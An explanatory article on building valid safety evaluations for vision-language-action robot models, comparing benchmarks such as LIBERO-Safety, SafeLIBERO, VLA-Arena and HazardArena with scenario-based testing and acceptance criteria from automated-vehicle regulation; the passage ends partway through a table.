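# Building valid safety evaluations for general-purpose robot foundation models

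## Robot foundation models and scenario-based testing of automated vehicles

A robot foundation model is a single model, trained on broad data, that controls robots across many tasks, objects and places. Industrial robots have mostly run programs that engineers wrote for one job, often behind a fence. A foundation model takes an instruction in ordinary language, such as "clean up the kitchen", and produces movements to suit whatever the robot's cameras show. Its safety is hard to evaluate because nobody can test it in every room it will enter. Evaluators have to judge it from a limited set of tests, and researchers currently tend to count collisions and other violations in scenes they picked themselves. Developers of automated vehicles have worked on the same problem for over a decade, and they came to organise their testing around scenarios, which describe a situation and how it unfolds.

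### From camera images to motion

The most common kind of robot foundation model is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review of the field, defines a VLA as a model that takes in images, language and the robot's state and outputs physical actions in real time. Developers usually start with a model that already relates images to text and train it further on recordings of robots at work.

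A current example is π0.7, a model of about five billion parameters from the company Physical Intelligence (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). It receives images from up to four cameras (one facing forward, one on each wrist and sometimes one facing back), a short history of earlier frames, the robot's joint positions and a written prompt. The prompt names the task and often the next step, such as "open the fridge door". It can also include a desired speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a label specifying no mistakes. A separate image model can add a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

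The model outputs an action chunk, which is a sequence of 50 motion commands for the joints or the gripper. Most of the robots that Ai and colleagues used carry out 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second of movement, but the robot executes only 15 or 25 of the commands before it switches to a newly predicted chunk. By then it is acting on images that are 0.3 to 0.5 seconds old, or somewhat older when computing time is included. This delay may matter a good deal when someone's hand enters the scene, even though it is harmless when the robot is folding a towel.

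*MANGO* (2026), a paper on generating pass-or-fail checks for VLAs, sets out the same loop in symbols. At step *t* the model receives an observation *o*ₜ = [*I*₁, …, *I*ₙ, ℓ, θ], where *I*₁ to *I*ₙ are camera images, ℓ is the instruction and θ is the robot's own state, and it returns a chunk of actions. Repeating this produces a sequence of chunks, and executing the sequence produces a trajectory, which is the series of states that follow. An episode, or rollout, is one attempt at one task from one starting state. Testers judge the trajectory rather than the commands, because the danger of a command depends on what is in the robot's way.

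π0.7 is already small by the standard of late 2026. *ScaleVLA* (2026), from November, takes the approach to 552 billion parameters.

### Success rates, and where the robots work

Developers score these models by how often they complete a task. In a simulator, a programmed check inspects the scene to determine, for example, whether the bowl is on the plate or the drawer is shut. The success rate is the share of episodes that pass. Most suites in LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated household tasks, contain ten tasks, and researchers commonly run each task 50 times, for 500 episodes per suite. RoboCasa uses the same kind of scoring in simulated kitchens with cupboards, appliances and varied layouts. If the true success rate is 95%, 500 independent episodes estimate it to within about two percentage points, which is enough to tell a good model from a mediocre one. But the check doesn't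 measure how the robot got there, so an arm that knocks over a bottle on its way to the plate still passes if the bowl arrives.

Trials on real robots also mostly measure skill. Ai and colleagues report success rate, throughput (successes per hour) and, for some tasks, how far the robot got through the task. They also tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from its training data, giving it sequences of three to six instructions. This is a demanding test of whether skills carry over to new places, but it still measures only skill, and in only six rooms. Even the "mistake" label in the prompt concerns competence, since annotators used it for errors such as a failed grasp or a wrong step.

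Sales figures are only a rough guide to how many such robots already work among people. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites a Counterpoint Research count of more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter of 2026, with most of the growth coming from theme parks, shops and public venues. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but only the low thousands were doing useful work; most of the rest went to entertainment. These counts also cover humanoids in general, not robots that run foundation models. A humanoid may not run one, and the foundation model π0.7 mostly runs on arms fixed to a table or a wheeled base.

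Paid work has begun in logistics. A customer quoted by Physical Intelligence uses the company's models to pack online orders, and HumanoidMegaHub reported in December that an Amazon model with 62 billion parameters was running on 500 robots. The warehouse operator GXO and the robot maker Apptronik have agreed to roll out up to 1,000 humanoids over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

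Home use is further off. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports results from the company Figure, whose Helix 2.5 model completed 56% of trials of tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reports that, as of July, the company 1X planned to put its NEO robot into American homes by the end of the year, at $20,000 or $499 a month, with human operators steering it at first.

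### Why automated driving stopped counting miles

Driving a vehicle a long way and counting the crashes is a poor way to show that it is safe. Serious crashes are so rare that a fleet would need hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate a low rate of fatal ones, and most of those miles would be uneventful. A mile of empty desert road counts for as much as a mile past a school at closing time. When a crash does happen, engineers cannot rerun it on the road with one detail changed. Every substantial software update also casts doubt on the evidence from earlier miles, because different software drove them.

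In scenario-based testing, the developer first states an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as only on motorways, in daylight, without snow and below 130 km/h. Engineers then describe scenarios within that domain at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words. A logical scenario gives each quantity in that description a range, ideally with a distribution over it. A concrete scenario fixes every value, so that engineers can run it in a simulator or on a test track. The numbers below are illustrative.

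| Level | On a motorway | In a kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A car from the next lane cuts in ahead of the automated vehicle | A person reaches across while the robot carries a kettle |
| Logical | Automated vehicle at 80–130 km/h; other car 0–40 km/h slower; gap of 5–60 m | Kettle moving at 0.1–0.5 m/s; water at 20–100 °C; hand approaching at 0.2–1.5 m/s from 10–60 cm away |
| Concrete | 110 km/h; 20 km/h slower; 15 m | 0.3 m/s; 95 °C; 1 m/s from 30 cm |

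In the concrete cut-in, the automated vehicle reaches the other car after 2.7 seconds if neither changes speed. In the concrete kitchen scenario, a hand and a kettle moving straight towards each other meet after 0.23 seconds, which is less time than π0.7 spends on one stretch of commands. If the tester made the hand a little slower and started it further away, the robot would have ample time to react. One logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones, so the result of a test depends on which of them the tester runs.

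Two more quantities connect such tests to the risk that people actually bear. Exposure is how often a situation arises in use, per hour of driving or per day in a home. Severity is how bad the harm is if it comes. Roughly,

risk = Σ (exposure to scenario *s*) × (probability of harm in *s*) × (severity of that harm),

summed over all scenarios in the ODD. A test informs only the probability in the middle. Exposure has to come from observing the world: people reach across a family's kitchen counter many times a day and hardly ever across a fenced packing station at night, so the same robot with the same test results poses a different risk in each.

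### Unsafe without a fault

Engineers traditionally thought of safety in terms of things that break. In road vehicles this is called functional safety, and ISO 26262 covers it for malfunctions of electrical and electronic parts, such as a short circuit in a brake controller or a dead sensor. Automated driving showed that a system can also be dangerous when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, a camera can work exactly to specification and still fail to pick out a white lorry against a bright sky. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this "safety of the intended functionality". As Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) explain in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, it addresses risk from foreseeable misuse and from functional insufficiencies, which are the limits of a system that is working as designed, whereas ISO 26262 addresses risk from malfunctions. A triggering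 condition is the circumstance that turns such a limit into hazardous behaviour, such as the bright sky in this example.

ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios within an operational design domain (ODD) by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows of them. Developers can address known hazardous scenarios by improving a sensor, changing a function or narrowing the ODD. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to address because developers cannot write tests for situations they have not thought of. Developers following the standard try to reduce the risk from both groups, partly by searching for unknown hazardous scenarios, but searching cannot prove that none remain.

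The distinction matters a great deal for robot foundation models. A robot's hardware can fail, and functional safety covers faults such as a slipping joint sensor. But when a VLA knocks a wine glass off the counter because it did not detect the glass, every part has worked and the network has produced the output its training led to. Patel and colleagues name two typical weaknesses of learned systems, unpredictable reactions to new events and inconsistent behaviour on similar inputs. A fault detector would find neither, because no component has failed. A backup computer running the same network would not help either, since it would miss the same glass.

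### The United Nations rules of 2026

Vehicle regulators have built these ideas into international rules. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first global framework for automated driving systems. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes its two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 will bind places where an authority must approve a vehicle before sale, such as the European Union, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, and has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own law.

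Neither text sets fixed performance figures. The manufacturer must show through a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that the system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" and presents no unreasonable risk. The evidence comes from simulation, closed tracks and real roads, which make up for each other's weaknesses. Simulation can cover thousands of concrete scenarios but may model the physics or the sensors incorrectly. Track tests can check the simulator on a few of those scenarios, and driving on open roads reveals situations that nobody thought to simulate. Virtual tools must also meet credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

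An audited safety management system accompanies the safety case and covers how the company and its suppliers design, test, update and monitor the product throughout its life. After launch, the manufacturer must report critical events promptly and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues report that these events include emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the ODD as well as collisions, so regulators should learn of some weaknesses before anyone is hurt. The rules also assume that the software does not keep learning in the vehicle, which would make the system on the road increasingly different from the one approved.

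Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In early reports, including those from UN News and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), it was expected to take effect within about a month of the June vote. However, the United Nations (2026) sent formal notice to member countries on 30 July, and they have six months from then to object. If more than a fifth object, the regulation will not be adopted. Otherwise, it would be considered adopted and enter into force at the end of the six months, about 30 January 2027. Regulation No. 175, on pedal errors, followed the same timetable, with notice on 23 December 2024 and entry into force on 23 June 2025, according to United Nations records.

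Much of the detail is still open. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), when the drafts went through committee in January, China's representative welcomed them but said more work was needed, and described a national regulation with more detailed provisions. In the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), Stefano Ammirati of the motoring federation also regards the rules as the start of an evolving framework, not a final validation of the technology.

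### Where a household robot differs from a car

In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) objects that policymakers who think about robots nearly always look to autonomous vehicles. Barez argues that cars move in a mapped world of fixed laws and predictable road layouts, unlike robots in a kitchen or a hospital room. Roads are less predictable than this suggests, which is why ISO 21448 has a category for unknown hazards. The contrast is still real, though, and it affects which parts of the driving methods a robot tester can use unchanged.

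An automated car performs the same task wherever it is going, which the regulation calls the dynamic driving task (steering, braking, signalling and so on), whereas a household robot's task is whatever somebody asks for. Ai and colleagues had π0.7 load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had not trained on, by talking it through the steps. They also had it go against a habit from its training data by putting dishes in the rubbish and rubbish in the dish bin. The instruction is therefore part of the scenario, and no developer can list all the instructions in advance. The other prompt settings are also part of the scenario. In their trials, Ai and colleagues asked for a speed that only about the fastest 15% of the recorded episodes had reached, and a robot running at a gentler setting might well behave more safely, or at least differently.

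The machine also varies. A regulator approves a motor vehicle together with its driving system, but one robot foundation model may run on many bodies. For example, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of industrial arms, although its training data had no examples of those arms doing laundry. The arms are also much longer and heavier than most in that data. A collision that would cause a bruise with a light arm could break a wrist with a heavy one.

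Traffic law settles many questions that testers of automated vehicles would otherwise have to answer, such as who had right of way and what the speed limit was. General-purpose robots have no equivalent code that specifies how close to a toddler they may carry a knife, or whether they may move a box of pills to wipe a shelf. Someone has to set these rules before a test can have a pass criterion.

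The largest difference between testing automated vehicles and testing robots is the role of contact. A car that touches another road user has almost always failed, so the number of collisions is fairly close to the number of harms. A robot has to grip, push, wipe and hand things over to do its work, so a tester who counted every contact would mark each success as a violation. Excluding intended contacts does not fully fix this, because a robot can harm someone without colliding with anything. In Barez's example of pouring from a kettle, the tilt, flow and path are the same whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

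## How current robot safety benchmarks choose their scenes

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven other approaches to evaluating robot safety, all from 2025 or 2026. Most of them run in simulators, where a robot can knock over a bottle thousands of times without real damage. Someone still has to decide where the bottle stands, what else is on the table and whether anyone is nearby. The researchers who built the four benchmarks below made these decisions themselves, in different ways.

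### Templates and ranges

The most elaborate of the four extends the LIBERO household tasks. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, define each task by four components:

𝒯 = ⟨𝒢, 𝒞, 𝒮, 𝒫⟩

𝒢 is the goal, such as a bowl standing on a plate. 𝒞 is the set of safety constraints, which the simulator checks at every time step. 𝒮 gives the distributions from which the simulator draws the starting positions of the robot and the objects, along with the paths of anything that moves. 𝒫 covers the environment, including camera position, lighting, surface textures and image noise. In automated driving, a specification like this is called a logical scenario, and each draw from it is called a concrete scenario.

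In LIBERO-Safety, the robot breaks a constraint if it touches a protected object, knocks something it is carrying into one, or presses on a delicate object harder than a set limit. The first breach ends the episode as a failure, so success means completing the task without a breach.

There are five suites of tasks. Each has three levels of difficulty with five tasks per level, which makes 75 tasks in all.

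| Suite | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping objects by a safe part | Object in its usual pose | Object shifted across the table | Object turned to an unfamiliar angle |
| Human-robot interaction | Simulated person in a standard position | Person and objects displaced | Instruction reworded |
| Avoiding obstacles on the table | Familiar obstacles, standing still | Moving obstacles | Unfamiliar shapes, standing still |
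| Avoiding a hand that holds an object | Hand still | Hand moving | Unfamiliar objects and hand poses |
| Refusing unsafe instructions | Openly harmful request | Request that hides a physical danger | Danger that depends on the context |

The hands come from GrabNet, a program that generates realistic human grasps, but their movement is much cruder. A moving hand travels back and forth along a line, or around a circle, at a steady pace whatever the robot does. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated people lack the unpredictability of real people, who might snatch a hand away or reach for the same cup as the robot. The hardest level of the human-robot interaction suite makes the wording of the instruction more difficult, but doesn't make the person less predictable.

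The software generated 7,603 scenes from these templates, with 953 different objects and 462 combinations of hand and object. A model's score comes from a much smaller sample of ten trials per task, which start from states recorded in advance and are repeated with three random seeds.

### Practising on the test's own tasks

Before testing, Cui and colleagues train every VLA on the benchmark itself. To make the training examples, a person marks a few key poses for each task, such as the position of the gripper just before it closes. A motion planner, given the exact position of every obstacle, then computes the path between the poses. Marking the poses takes 1.8 minutes per task, compared with 7.4 minutes for steering the robot through the whole motion by hand.

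Cui and colleagues generated 500 paths for each of the 40 L0 and L1 tasks outside the refusal suite. After human screening, 19,664 collision-free demonstrations remained for training. These exclude the L2 tasks, which test whether a model can handle situations the demonstrations don't cover. However, the model's original training data may include similar objects or hands.

The physical tests covered eight VLAs: OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0.5, UniVLA, VLA-JEPA and two versions of Nvidia's GR00T. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, an earlier model, performed best overall. It succeeded in 83–89% of episodes in the human-robot interaction suite, 57–63% around tabletop obstacles and 51–59% around hands. In the grasping suite, its success rate fell from 79% at L0 to 35% at L2. The older OpenVLA's success rate did not exceed 22% at any level of any suite.

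The difficulty levels reflect how hard the designers expected each task to be, which doesn't always match how hard it is for the models. Seven of the eight models succeeded more often around moving hands (L1) than around still ones (L0). The two levels contain different tasks, so this doesn't show that moving hands are easier to avoid.

Practice on the benchmark had a much larger effect on collisions. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in one.

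| Training on demonstrations | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| None from the benchmark | 75.7% | 80.3% |
| Demonstrations without obstacles | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| 50 safe demonstrations per task | 12.7% | 20.0% |
| 500 safe demonstrations per task | 10.0% | 11.7% |

The two lower figures for π0.5 come from the hardest level of the hand-avoidance suite. Cui and colleagues do not name the suite for the upper two rows, so only the rough size of the gap is informative. The last step for π0.5, a fall from 12.7% to 10.0%, may also mean little, because it would be a difference of four collisions over 150 episodes, the number used for each of the main results.

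Even so, the gap between the upper and lower halves of the table is too large to ignore. A model with a collision rate of 10% has trained on hundreds of examples per task in the same simulator, with the same kinds of obstacle and a planner demonstrating how to avoid them. A robot new to someone's kitchen has had no such practice there. Cui and colleagues included the untrained models to show that ordinary training does not teach a robot to avoid collisions, and the figures support this.

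A robot can also have a low collision rate because it makes little progress on its task. Around stationary, familiar tabletop obstacles, π0.5 collided in 2.7% of episodes, succeeded in 58.0%, and did neither in the remaining 39%. When Cui and colleagues reviewed failed trials, they mostly saw robots that hesitated until time ran out, moved the arm into a position it could not get out of, or picked up the wrong object. If a robot hesitates at a safe distance from an obstacle, it avoids a collision, but the trial doesn't show how it would have behaved closer to the obstacle.

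They also varied the conditions for π0.5 one at a time. Image noise and unfamiliar objects each raised the collision rate from 2.7% to 3.3%, while rearranging the objects raised it to 6.3%. The success rate stayed between 56% and 61% throughout, so a tester who measured only success would have missed the increase in collisions.

For the refusal suite, Cui and colleagues tested two other models, which judged from a still picture and a written instruction whether the action was safe. The language model Qwen3-8B generated the instructions. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80% of the openly harmful instructions but only 20% of those whose danger depended on context. RynnBrain-CoP refused 56% and 36%. No robot moved in these tests, so they measure whether a model recognises a danger when prompted to judge safety, and a VLA gets no such prompt while carrying out a task.

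### Obstacles placed in the robot's path

The original LIBERO tasks are a poor test of collision avoidance because the robot rarely has anything to collide with. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give this reason in *VLSA* for building SafeLIBERO, which adds everyday objects as obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks. At Level I the obstacle stands near the object the robot has to pick up, and at Level II it blocks the robot's path. Each task has 50 episodes at each level, with the objects' positions varied each time, for a total of 1,600 episodes.

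Their main safety measure is the collision avoidance rate, the percentage of episodes without any collision. Unlike in LIBERO-Safety, a collision does not end the episode, so a robot can hit the obstacle and still complete the task. Without protection, π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1% of episodes and completed the task in 57.8%, so in at least 40% of episodes it hit something and still completed the task. OpenVLA-OFT avoided collisions in about 11% of episodes, averaged over the four suites (the paper reports an average of 5.7%, which does not match its figures for the individual suites).

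Hu and colleagues built the benchmark to test a safety layer called AEGIS, which sits between the VLA and the robot:

1. A vision-language model looks at the scene, reads the instruction and names the one object most likely to be in the way.
2. An object detector finds that object in the camera image, and depth cameras supply its position and shape.
3. The software encloses the obstacle in one ellipsoid and the robot's gripper in another.
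4. At every time step it compares the VLA's command *u*ᵥₗₐ with what the gap between the ellipsoids allows, and changes the command as little as possible.

The last step solves

minimise ‖*u* − *u*ᵥₗₐ‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −10*h*,

where *h* is roughly the clearance between the two ellipsoids. The constraint limits how fast the gap may close. At a clearance of 10 cm the gripper may approach at up to 1 m/s, at 1 cm only at 0.1 m/s, and at zero it may not approach at all. If the VLA's command already satisfies the constraint, the robot carries it out unchanged.

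AEGIS raised the share of episodes in which π0.5 avoided collisions from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the robot no longer knocked obstacles over in front of the objects it needed. On the suite of long tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that a detour can take the robot into positions that its training data hardly covered, such as unusually high above the table, and that the robot sometimes fails to return.

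The proof that AEGIS prevents collisions between the gripper and the obstacle assumes that the software has found the right obstacle and enclosed it completely. The software sometimes picked the wrong object, misjudged the obstacle's position or trimmed away part of its shape, so such collisions still occurred in 31% of episodes. The ellipsoid also covers only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can hit things.

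π0.5 collides in 83% of SafeLIBERO episodes, but in 2.7% of LIBERO-Safety episodes with still, familiar obstacles. For SafeLIBERO, the model had learned the tasks on clear tables, and Hu and colleagues then put an obstacle in the path it had learned. For LIBERO-Safety, it had seen hundreds of ways around obstacles for each task. Since the model is the same, most of the gap probably comes from the choice of scenes and training.

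### Spills, blades and power sockets

*VLA-Arena* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes hazards beyond obstacles. Five of its eleven suites concern safety: avoiding still obstacles, avoiding moving ones, keeping clear of hazards such as a lit candle, holding dangerous tools by the handle, and carrying containers without spilling. The levels again run from L0 to L2. In the spilling suite, for example, the container is empty at L0, half full at L1, and full at L2.

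Models train only on L0, with 50 human demonstrations per task. The obstacle suite's workspace is clear at L0, so unlike in LIBERO-Safety, the models first encounter obstacles in the test. Zhang and colleagues also added L1 demonstrations to π0's training, keeping the number of training steps the same. Its success rate rose from 36% to 90% with one obstacle, but only from 38% to 40% with two. Training on one level mostly improved the score at that level, which is a reason to read LIBERO-Safety's L0 and L1 results as performance on levels the models trained on.

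To measure safety, VLA-Arena adds up a cost over the whole episode:

CC(τ) = Σₖ Σₜ *c*ₖ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Here τ is the trajectory, and *c*ₖ is positive whenever the robot's state *s*ₜ and action *a*ₜ break constraint *k* at time step *t*, and zero otherwise. A gripper that rests against a forbidden object for two seconds therefore adds more to the total cost than one that brushes past it. As with the collision rate, a model can get a low cost by hardly acting, and Zhang and colleagues point out that some did. On the hardest grasping tasks, π0 had a cost of 0.5 and never succeeded. UniVLA carried full containers successfully in 54% of episodes, with a cost of 16.4.

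*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds its scenes in pairs, called twins, to help distinguish safety from incompetence. Both twins require the same movement in the same layout, but in one the result is dangerous. For example, a robot might have to put a power bank on a tray in the safe twin and on a stove top in the unsafe one. If a model completes the safe task but not the unsafe one, incompetence is a less likely explanation for the difference.

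Chen and colleagues trained four VLAs on 600 demonstrations of six safe tasks, then tested them on safe and unsafe versions of each task, with 300 episodes per task. The unsafe versions included pushing a metal utensil into a power strip, dropping a pill into a drinking glass and throwing valuables in the bin. On the power-strip task, π0's completion rate rose about as much for the unsafe version, from 2% early in training to 44% after it, as for the safe version, from 8% to 47%.

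Counting only completed hazards would understate the problem. Chen and colleagues also recorded how often the robot reached the point just before the harm, such as holding the utensil at the socket. π0 got that far in 80% of episodes of the unsafe power-strip task and 78% of episodes of the safe one. Many of the failures to electrify the utensil were fumbles. The model was safer with the egg. It put one in the microwave in 7% of episodes and came close in 11%, compared with 18% and 35% for the safe version of the task.

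### Where the scenes come from

None of the four papers describes taking scenes from accident records or from logs of what happens in homes and workplaces. HazardArena comes closest to using a systematic source. It derives seven categories of hazard (food, property, chemicals, privacy, fire, personal safety and electricity) from ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots, and from AutoRT, a Google DeepMind robot system. This gives some assurance that the benchmark does not omit a whole type of danger.

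A hazard analysis would go further by starting from a particular robot and its intended use, working out what could go wrong at each step, and estimating how likely and how serious each outcome is. Chen and colleagues instead pair a hazardous object with a vulnerable target from the same category and write an instruction that brings them together. Their inventory therefore lists both dropping sodium metal into water and pouring water on a laptop, even though few households have sodium. It also includes scenes with a baby or an adult in danger, but none of these is among the six tasks they tested.

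The other three benchmarks start from the robot's existing tasks. SafeLIBERO reuses LIBERO tasks and adds obstacles in the arm's path. VLA-Arena grades its tasks by how far they depart from the training data, so an L2 scene is one the model was not trained on, whether or not it is common in homes. LIBERO-Safety draws lighting, positions and textures from wide ranges and makes no claim about which combinations are typical. Its hand shapes are based on how people grasp things, but nobody measured how often hands appear in a robot's path or how fast they move there.

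| Benchmark | Source of scenes | People present | Episodes per task | What counts as a violation | Frequency of occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Safety | Authors' task templates, with random variation | Yes, simulated people and hands | 30 (10 trials, 3 seeds) | Forbidden contact or excessive grip force; in the refusal suite, accepting a hazardous instruction | None |
| SafeLIBERO | LIBERO tasks with added obstacles | No | 100 (50 at each level) | Any collision during the episode | None |
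| VLA-Arena | Authors' tasks, graded by distance from the training data | No | 20 | Breaking a task's constraints, with a cost for each time step | None |
| HazardArena | Object pairs from seven hazard categories | Not in the six tested tasks | 300 (half safe, half unsafe) | Completing the hazardous task; near-completion recorded separately | None |

The last column matters because every average weights scenes by some frequency, even when nobody chose it. A suite in LIBERO-Safety has the same number of tasks at each level, so its average gives equal weight to a still obstacle, a moving one and an unfamiliar one. In the risk sum, this amounts to assuming equal exposure to all three.

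### Tests for comparing models

Most of these researchers did not set out to certify anything. Hu and colleagues wanted to know whether AEGIS worked, so they ran π0.5 with and without it on the same scenes, which is a sensible test. Chen and colleagues wanted to expose a weakness, and a handful of well-matched scenes is enough for that. Cui and colleagues call their benchmark a foundation for future work and say that simulation cannot fully capture real contact, hardware delays or human behaviour. Fan and colleagues state most explicitly that their thresholds are not for certifying the safety of hardware.

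VLA-Arena's stated aim is to find the limits of what models can do and how they fail. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) places it among benchmarks that measure safety alongside general ability to study the trade-off between them. Other researchers also use it to rank models. *StellaVLA* (2026), for example, compares seven models by their success rate on it and puts its own first, with 63% overall against 44% for π0.5. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) criticises the wider field for treating safety as one attribute among many, which benchmarks tend to approximate by occasional collisions or infer from task success.

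Hard, artificial scenes are useful for comparing models because all the models face the same scenes, and a test that every model passes cannot rank them. But the ranking can still depend on the mix of scenes. The version of *VLA-Arena* accepted at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 reports that the ranking of models changes between difficulty levels.

LIBERO-Safety's results show how much this could matter to a buyer. Around still, familiar obstacles, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 65.3% of episodes and π0.5 in 58.0%. Around moving ones the order reversed, with 41.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and 62.7% for π0.5. Suppose that a share *p* of a robot's jobs involves moving obstacles and the rest involve still ones. The expected success rates, in per cent, are then

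OpenVLA-OFT: 65.3 − 24.0*p*
π0.5: 58.0 + 4.7*p*

The two models are equal when *p* is about 0.25. OpenVLA-OFT would be the better choice for a storeroom where fewer than a quarter of the jobs involve something moving, and π0.5 would be better for a busier place. To choose between them, the buyer would have to measure *p* at their own site.

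## Stating the safety claim and the acceptance criterion

Unlike a benchmark for comparing models, an evaluation that supports a decision to deploy a robot needs a definition of "safe enough". According to an outline by METI, Japan's economy ministry, developers following ISO 34502, the international standard for scenario-based testing of automated vehicles, therefore set a safety target before they choose any scenarios.

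A testable claim names the robot, the policy, the conditions, the harm and the limit. An example is "In kitchens where only adults are present, this arm, running this version of the policy at this speed setting, causes a burn needing medical treatment less than once per million hours of operation." The same statement about a heavier arm or an updated policy would be a different claim.

### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

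| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This policy can fail in this way | One recorded episode, with enough detail for others to repeat it |
| Version B is safer than version A on this set of scenes | Both versions run on the same scenes, with enough episodes to rule out chance |
| The policy handles a listed set of situations | A range of conditions and a pass mark for each situation, and tests spread across the range |
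| Its harm rate in a stated domain is below a limit | All of the above for the domain's main hazards, plus exposure, severity, a statistical bound and a check against real robots |
| It poses no unreasonable risk there | A safety case that also covers faults, misuse, unknown hazards and monitoring after launch, and a reason for accepting the risk that remains |

Chen and colleagues needed only one episode to show that π0 can push a metal utensil into a power strip. The claim holds even though few owners would ask for this. However, no number of harmless episodes could have proved that π0 never does it.

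A comparison is also fairly cheap to support, as with the AEGIS trials on SafeLIBERO, but it holds only for the scenes tested.

An evaluator who claims that a policy handles a situation has to say what counts as handling it. π0.5's 2.7% collision rate around still obstacles might be acceptable if the obstacles are plastic cups, but hardly if they are hands. Even 150 independent episodes without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate of up to 2%.

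A claim about harm in use also depends on how much the robot does. A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time will still make 100 mistakes a day (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026, *What “Safe Robot” Means*). Most of those mistakes may be harmless, so the evaluator needs the exposure and severity terms of the risk sum.

Regulators of automated vehicles ask for a claim of no unreasonable risk. Testing alone cannot establish that claim, because somebody has to decide how much risk is reasonable.

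### A rate limit or a reference model

ISO 34502 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) describes two typical ways to make a safety target testable. The standard covers automated driving on motorways and similar roads, but neither method depends on roads.

A rate limit caps how often a measurable behaviour may occur while the system operates in its domain. One of the standard's examples is that a critical hazardous behaviour does not occur during a set number of test hours. Another, for a single component, is that the perception software passes on wrongly perceived objects less than once in a set number of hours.

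With a reference model, the tester compares the system with a simulated competent agent in the same scenario. In the standard's example, the automated vehicle must prevent any accident that a modelled competent and careful human driver would prevent.

A rate limit addresses total risk, but it can hide a dangerous task among many safe ones. A robot that mostly folds towels could meet an hourly limit on burns even if it scalded someone nearly every time it carried soup past a child. Comparing the robot with a reference model of a careful person would expose this problem if the scenario was on the test list. But matching a careful person in every listed scenario doesn't show how many people the robot will injure in a year. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) combines the two forms by requiring Waymo's system to do at least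 as well as a model of an attentive driver within each group of scenarios.

Either way, the developer needs a reason for choosing a particular level. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) surveys the principles that engineers use and treats "safe enough" as a matter for argument that a number alone cannot settle. Under a positive risk balance, the new system must do less harm overall than the human activity it replaces. GAMAB, named for its French initials, requires the system to be at least as good as comparable systems already in use. Minimum endogenous mortality limits the added risk relative to the lowest natural death rate of any age group. ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", requires the developer to keep reducing the risk as long as the cost is reasonable.

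The principle also determines what data the developer must collect. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), minimum endogenous mortality requires statistics from the market where the system will operate, while ALARP requires a study of whether further safety measures are feasible.

### The European rules for automated vehicles

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that work in a set area, drive a fixed route or park themselves. It defines risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain (ODD).

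The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, drawing on accident data where they exist, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the technology. A footnote suggests an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours, based on accidents involving buses, coaches, lorries and cars in the EU. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk.

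For emergencies, the regulation specifies which collisions the vehicle must avoid. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid hitting it if the time to collision is longer than

*v*/(2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where *v* is the speed at which the automated vehicle is closing on the other one, β is its maximum braking, ρ is the delay before it starts to brake and τ is the time it takes to reach full braking. With seated, belted passengers, the regulation assumes 6 m/s², 0.1 s and 0.3 s. At a closing speed of 30 km/h (8.3 m/s) the three terms are 0.69, 0.10 and 0.15 s, which makes 0.94 s, or a gap of about 8 m.

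| Closing speed | Passengers seated and belted | Passengers standing or unbelted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.48 s | 0.74 s |
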